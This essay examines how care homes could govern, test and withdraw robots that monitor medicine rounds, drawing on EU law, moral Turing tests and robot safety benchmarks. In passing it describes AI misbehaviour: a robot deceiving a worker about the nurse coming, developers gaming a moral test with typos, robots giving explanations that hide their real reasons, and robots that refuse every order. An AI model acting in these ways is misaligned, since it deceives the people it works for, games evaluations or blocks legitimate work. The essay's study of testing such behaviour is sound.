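Williams (2024) points out that roboticists hold substantial power because they choose what to build and where to deploy it, and offers a framework for analysing that power in its social and historical setting. In *Degrees of Freedom*, Williams (2025) argues that robotics tends to reinforce white patriarchal power. In *No Justice, No Robots*, Williams and Haring (2023) warn American roboticists that by working with the police they risk lending legitimacy to bad actors and having their technology misused. These warnings carry some weight because Williams also co-wrote many of the experimental papers that support robots' refusals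 and rebukes.

The public seem to want moral robots and to distrust whoever would program them. Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025) surveyed 271 people in Sweden for *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*. Of the 84 whose comments they analysed, 16 had concerns about morality. One wrote that a robot needs enough morality to stop people from using it to harm others, then asked what is right and wrong. Another objected that the answer would depend on the programmer's opinions. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, so they may not resemble night staff or residents.

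A care home can't remove the programmer's influence, but it can make changes to the robot visible. It could require the manager and a staff representative to agree to any change in what the robot reports, and let staff and families read a list of past changes. The manager could then no longer quietly exempt herself, nor could the night staff quietly switch off the rule about unseen doses. The list should also include the maker's software updates, since these can change the robot's behaviour without anyone in the home changing a setting.

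### Who answers for a mistake

If the robot wrongly reports the care worker, he needs a person or a company to answer for it. Which one depends on what went wrong:

| Cause of the wrong report | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The robot's model mistook returning tablets for taking them | The maker, which trained and tested it |
| The home set the robot to report every pocketed tablet as a theft | The home, which operates it |
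| The company that owns the robot put off an update that corrected a known error | The owner |
| The nurse accused the man without watching the recording | The nurse, and the home that employs her |

Mistakes will often have several causes. The maker may say that the home set the threshold too low, and the home may say that the maker never explained the setting. Resolving this requires a record of the software version, the settings and the reason for each report. That record should describe the robot's decisions, so that it doesn't become another record of what staff do.

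The law protects people injured by a robot better than people wrongly accused because of one. A revised EU directive on product liability covers products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was negligent. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not damage to reputation. A resident who received a double dose because of a faulty robot might have a claim against the maker, but a care worker who lost his job over a false alarm would probably have to rely on employment or defamation law, and his claim would usually be against the care home.

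Companies can also be sued for missed reports, as British Columbia's lawsuit shows. If courts penalise only the failure to report, a company that keeps monitoring has a reason to report too much, because a wrong accusation will cost it less than a missed report. Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, is broader. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), the safety advocate Wyatt Tessari L'Allié says the bill's effectiveness will depend on the details. The most important detail for a wrongly accused person would be a right to have the report corrected everywhere it has been sent.

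### What EU law rules out

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A robot that falsely tells the care worker that the nurse is coming deceives him, but if he then returns the tablets, it is hard to identify any significant harm. The law therefore permits some interventions that a care home should still reject.

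The Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot may not infer from the care worker's face or voice that he feels guilty. It may still observe him putting two tablets in his pocket, because that is an action. The Act doesn't count pain as an emotion, so the robot can also check whether the resident is in pain.

These bans cover particular functions, and Lintvedt criticises EU regulation of robots for this narrow focus, which misses the broader effects of a robot's constant presence. A robot that stands in the corridor and records who goes in and out would break neither ban, but it could fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include AI meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Employers must tell workers before using such a system and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due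 to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so a home that buys a robot now has to check which date applies.

EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. The home therefore can't let a robot's alarm dismiss the care worker automatically. If a manager signed the dismissal without looking at the evidence, her decision would be a formality, so the home should require her to watch the recording and hear his explanation first.

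## Testing whether a robot is competent enough for its role

A manager who watches the recording before dismissing anyone will catch some of the robot's mistakes. But a care home should know how many mistakes to expect before it lets the robot take part in the medicine round. The robot has to know the norms of the round, tell a swallowed tablet from a pocketed one, ask politely, refuse false entries and call the nurse when it should. The home therefore has to decide what would count as evidence that the robot can do these things.

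### Passing for a human

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people who exchange written messages with it can tell it from a human. The philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues adapted this idea to ethics in 2000. In a moral Turing test, people compare a machine's moral judgements with a human's, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. Some researchers treat passing as a design goal. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* proposes training agents in simple simulated worlds and describes one in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing.

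A machine can pass such a test by imitating the way people talk. *A moral Turing test* reports experiments in which participants read justifications for moral choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Typing errors, the length of the text, the word "I" and words such as "lives" and "save" affected their guesses. A developer could probably improve a model's score by adding a few typing errors, without improving any of its decisions.

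A machine can also fail a Moral Turing Test by being better than people. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 US adults judged moral evaluations without knowing their source, and rated GPT-4's higher than the human ones on almost every dimension. A care-home robot that was always patient and never covered for a friend would be easy to distinguish from human staff, but the home would have no reason to object.

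Thomas and Hussain (2023) object in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that the test measures conversation rather than action. A robot could talk sensibly about honesty and then enter the false dose.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016) also consider the test insufficient in *Against the moral Turing test* and propose verification instead. Designers would build the robot so that it explicitly represents the norms behind its decisions and lets others see how it made each decision. In the care home, an inspector could check the log and find the rule about unseen doses beside every refusal.

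Verification works well for the short list of hard rules about medicine, but less well for the norms a language model interprets, because nobody has written those down in a form an inspector could trace. It also can't show that the robot's information is right. For example, a robot may correctly apply the rule about unseen doses to a resident who swallowed her tablets while a curtain blocked its camera.

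Another possible test is to ask people how moral the robot seems. In an experiment published in 2026, participants put moral questions to Delphi, the model trained on crowdworkers' judgements, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated both versions highly for moral competence, although neither gave reasons for its verdicts. They also found the system trustworthy but were hesitant to rely on such systems in future.

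These ratings show that people will credit a machine with moral competence after hearing only its verdicts. A care home can't use them to determine whether its robot refuses an entry because nobody saw the resident take the dose or because it refuses every entry after ten o'clock. The researchers had also told these participants to question the machine, and a care worker might rate a robot differently just after it had questioned them.

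### Right answers and right reasons

In 2026 a group that included Google DeepMind researchers published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether language models give moral answers for the right reasons. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes it with help from the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author. May distinguishes moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This is a narrower use of "competence" than Malle and Scheutz's, which also covers vocabulary and communication.

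Suppose that a robot calls the nurse whenever somebody at a bedside puts a hand in a pocket. In a test with ten staged thefts it would perform perfectly, but it would also call her about a man reaching for a handkerchief. The roadmap has several proposals for exposing this kind of success:

1. **Use new questions.** Models have read most published moral problems and the commentary on them, so a right answer may come from memory. Testers should write unfamiliar cases, including some that tempt the model to guess what the questioner wants to hear.
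2. **Change the wording and format.** Models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple-choice and when it asked for a brief reply. Testers should run each case in several versions.
3. **Change the facts.** Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should vary relevant and irrelevant details and check that only the relevant ones change the answer.
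4. **Test in different cultures.** Norms vary between places and professions. May and his co-authors think no clever test can solve this problem, and suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

According to the roadmap, competence is probably the best evidence that a robot will perform reliably at scale. A test covers only some of the situations a robot will meet, and a robot that responds to the right considerations is more likely to cope with the others. Competence therefore matters even to a care home that only needs a robot to do the right thing, whatever the reason.

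The strength of this answer depends on the robot's job. If a robot only refuses to record unseen doses, good performance in tests would be fairly convincing evidence of its competence, because a home can stage most of the ways a tablet might leave a bedside. Tests would be weaker evidence for a robot that decided how hard to press a frightened resident to take her medicine, because it would need to respond to her actual reasons for refusing, and nobody could stage every such conversation.

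Most existing tests measure performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluation papers from 2020 to 2025 and say that evaluations have mainly checked whether models match human judgements. They want testers to examine the quality and consistency of a model's reasoning, and to give the model unfiltered information.

A robot's competence seems to depend a good deal on whether it can filter out irrelevant details. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues) found that language models did better than non-experts on the short stories researchers usually use, but several did worse than people when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details. A ward is much more like the harder test, since the robot also has to ignore the television, the visitors and the tea trolley.

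*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades both what models decide in moral cases and how they reach the decision. According to *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, a blog post about the results, models averaged 77.5% for avoiding harmful recommendations but only 41.5% for weighing competing considerations and justifying the trade-off. A model with those scores might be safe to consult about whether to hide a resident's tablets in her food without her consent, because one answer is plainly harmful. It would be less useful to a carer deciding whether to wake a resident in pain who has only just fallen asleep.

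### What the robot benchmarks measure

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built ASIMOV, the longest series of safety tests for robots. In the original version, Sermanet and colleagues gave models a scene and an instruction and asked whether the instruction was undesirable. In one example, a recycling robot is told to ignore a curious child beside it and crush the rubbish. Human raters voted on the right answers, and the best combination of model and written rules agreed with them 84.3% of the time.

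This is a useful test of command rejection, but the order to record a dose as given would be hard to represent in it. The scene and the instruction look harmless together because the event that makes the entry false happened at the bedside a few minutes earlier.

ASIMOV-2.0, the version with injury reports and accident videos, shows how much worse a robot can be at recognising dangers when it has to watch instead of read. Jindal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was 40% less accurate with video than with text, and that Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller drop. In 56% of the videos, its estimate of the last moment when the injury could be prevented was within half a second of the human raters' answer.

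The smaller, faster models suit a robot because they can run on board all the time, but they were generally weaker. On written scenarios, GPT-5 Mini was 20% less accurate than the full GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. A home should therefore ask for scores from the model that will run on its robot, not from the largest one its maker offers.

These are 2025 models, and their successors are better. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's newer model for planning a robot's actions found the moment of a critical event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It was much less accurate at judging how far a task had progressed, sorting video frames into the correct one of five stages of completion 57.4% of the time. A robot that keeps the medicine record needs both skills, because a person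 who has put a tablet in their mouth may not have swallowed it yet.

The same release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which comes closer to testing intervention than the earlier tests. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises that a task is impossible and asks for a human when it is uncertain. The refusals and requests for a human resemble the care robot's refusal and its call to the nurse, except that the robot is uncertain about its own task rather than about what a colleague is doing.

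Physical caution may even conflict with a robot's job. Hansen and Xu say that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and restarted it when the area was clear. This is sensible in a factory, but a care robot has to work within reach of people all day. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds that this stopping feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a home would need a separate mechanism that meets a safety standard.

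In *EmbodiSafety*, a newer benchmark published in November, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that testing whether models follow rules or answer yes-or-no questions correctly does not show whether they understand a hazard and can act safely. Their test has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over time. The longer tasks are closer to the tablets case, in which the robot may ask a question, hear an excuse, refuse an entry and call the nurse, and could go wrong at any of these steps.

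The nearest equivalents for social norms are video tests, such as the one by Rezaei and colleagues, in which models did far worse than people. No such score can certify a robot for a particular building. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after their release, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it checks a model under test conditions and does not determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

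### A test plan for the care home

A care home would have to assemble its own evidence, and some of the measures it needs don't exist yet:

| What the home needs to know | Closest existing measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many violations the robot misses | Video tests of norms and physical danger | A test on medicine rounds, with hours in which nothing happens |
| How often it intervenes wrongly | Benchmarks that count needless interventions | Rates for real staff over several months |
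| Whether its responses are proportionate | Ratings of how harsh a reply sounds | Ratings by people the robot has actually corrected or reported |
| Whether rewording changes its response | Rephrased moral questions for language models | The same check with speech, gestures and camera images |
| Whether its explanations are true | Logs of explicit rules | A standard test for explanations that a language model writes |
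| How it affects residents and staff | Medicine records, pain scales and staff surveys | Studies that last longer than one session |
| When to withdraw it | Ordinary incident reports | Agreed limits for a robot that judges people's conduct |

Testing could run in three stages: acted scenes in an empty room, then a period on the ward in which the robot records what it would have done but does not intervene, and finally live use with a few functions switched on. Staff and residents, or those who decide for them, should agree to each stage, since even a silent trial puts them on camera.

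Real thefts are too rare to measure how many the robot misses, with only ten in 10,000 rounds in the earlier example. The home would need actors to stage thefts, mixed with scenes of refused tablets, postponed doses and stock counts. If the robot caught 45 of 50 staged thefts, its true detection rate for such scenes could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. The rate on the ward would probably be lower, because real thieves take more care than actors not to be seen.

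**Wrongful interventions.** The silent trial is well suited to testing for wrongful interventions because innocent rounds are plentiful. If the robot wrongly flags a share p of innocent rounds, the chance that it flags none of n such rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for p = 0.001 and n = 3,000. If the robot flagged nobody in 3,000 innocent rounds, the home would therefore have good reason to think that the robot's false alarm rate was below 0.1%, the level at which about half of its theft alarms would be correct. At 100 rounds a day, this would take a month. If the robot made one mistake, the home would need about 4,700 rounds to reach the same conclusion.

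The calculation assumes that errors on different rounds are independent, but one man who carries refused tablets in his pocket could account for every false alarm. The home should therefore also count how many different staff members the robot flagged, and how many times it flagged the person flagged most often.

To test whether the robot's responses are proportionate, staff, residents and relatives could watch the acted scenes and rate each response from "not enough" to "too much", as Jackson and colleagues' participants did. They should rate both what the robot says and everything that follows from it, including any report to the manager. The raters will sometimes disagree, and the home should look at the disagreements before averaging the ratings.

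**Stability.** The roadmap's advice about changing words and facts carries over easily to a robot. In the starting scene, the care worker pockets the painkillers and tells the robot to record the dose as given. Testers then change one detail at a time:

| Change | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| He says "tick off room four" instead | Refuse, as before |
| He is a temporary worker | Refuse, in the same tone |
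| It is Monday, not Tuesday | Refuse, as before |
| The resident swallows the tablets in front of the robot | Record the dose |
| He asks it to record that she refused them | Record this as his statement |

The home should score the robot separately on changes that matter and changes that don't, because a robot that refused every order would be perfectly stable in the top three rows but wrong in the other two.

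**Explanations.** The same scenes help check whether the robot's stated reason for refusing is the real one. It says it can't record a dose it didn't see her take. If it still refuses after she has swallowed the tablets in plain view, either it didn't see her take them or something else caused the refusal. Testers should be able to tell which from the log of what its camera detected.

Testers could also remove the rule about unseen doses from a copy of the robot's software and run the original scene again. If the copy still refuses, it has another reason for refusing, perhaps a general suspicion of the man. That reason might be legitimate, but the robot's explanation would then be incomplete at best.

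Jindal and colleagues trained models to reason in writing about a robot's physical limits before answering, and these models broke fewer limits than the leading general models. People can spot mistakes in such reasoning, but it may leave out something that affected the decision. The home should therefore also change the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes.

**Effects on residents and staff.** The home needs a count that doesn't depend on the robot, such as tablets in stock compared with tablets signed for, along with nurses' ratings of residents' pain. Counting missed doses in the medicine record will mislead the home, because a robot that refuses to record unseen doses will increase the number of recorded misses even if residents get the same medicine as before.

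The home should also look for harm that nobody will report. Trainees may ask fewer questions about doses, and residents may confide less at night. To check whether staff still notice problems themselves, the home could, with their agreement, hold occasional drills in which an actor pockets a dose while the robot's alerts are off. A nurse would make sure that nobody goes without medicine.

A home with several floors could introduce the robot on one floor at a time, in random order, and compare the floors. This would take months, which is an advantage because staff need time to learn what the robot detects and either get used to it or find ways round it. With so few floors, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

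**Withdrawal.** The home should write down its conditions for switching the robot off before anyone relies on it. Some events should stop it at once, such as an injury, a false entry in the record or a failure to raise the alarm when it saw somebody hit a resident. For wrongful flags, the home should set a monthly limit. A robot that wrongly flags one round in 1,000 will average three wrongful flags a month at 100 rounds a day. If the limit is eight, the home will suspend a robot with this error rate only about once in seven years. But if the error rate doubles, the robot will reach eight in only about a quarter of months, so a cautious home would choose a lower limit and accept more needless suspensions.

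The home can withdraw some of the robot's functions and keep others. If its questions upset staff, for example, the home can switch those off and keep the refusals. After a software update, the robot should repeat the acted scenes, because the earlier results came from the old software. Neither the company that sells the robot nor a manager whose conduct it might report should decide whether to withdraw it. Whoever does decide should also have a plan for the first night without the robot, when staff who have stopped checking each dose will need to start again.
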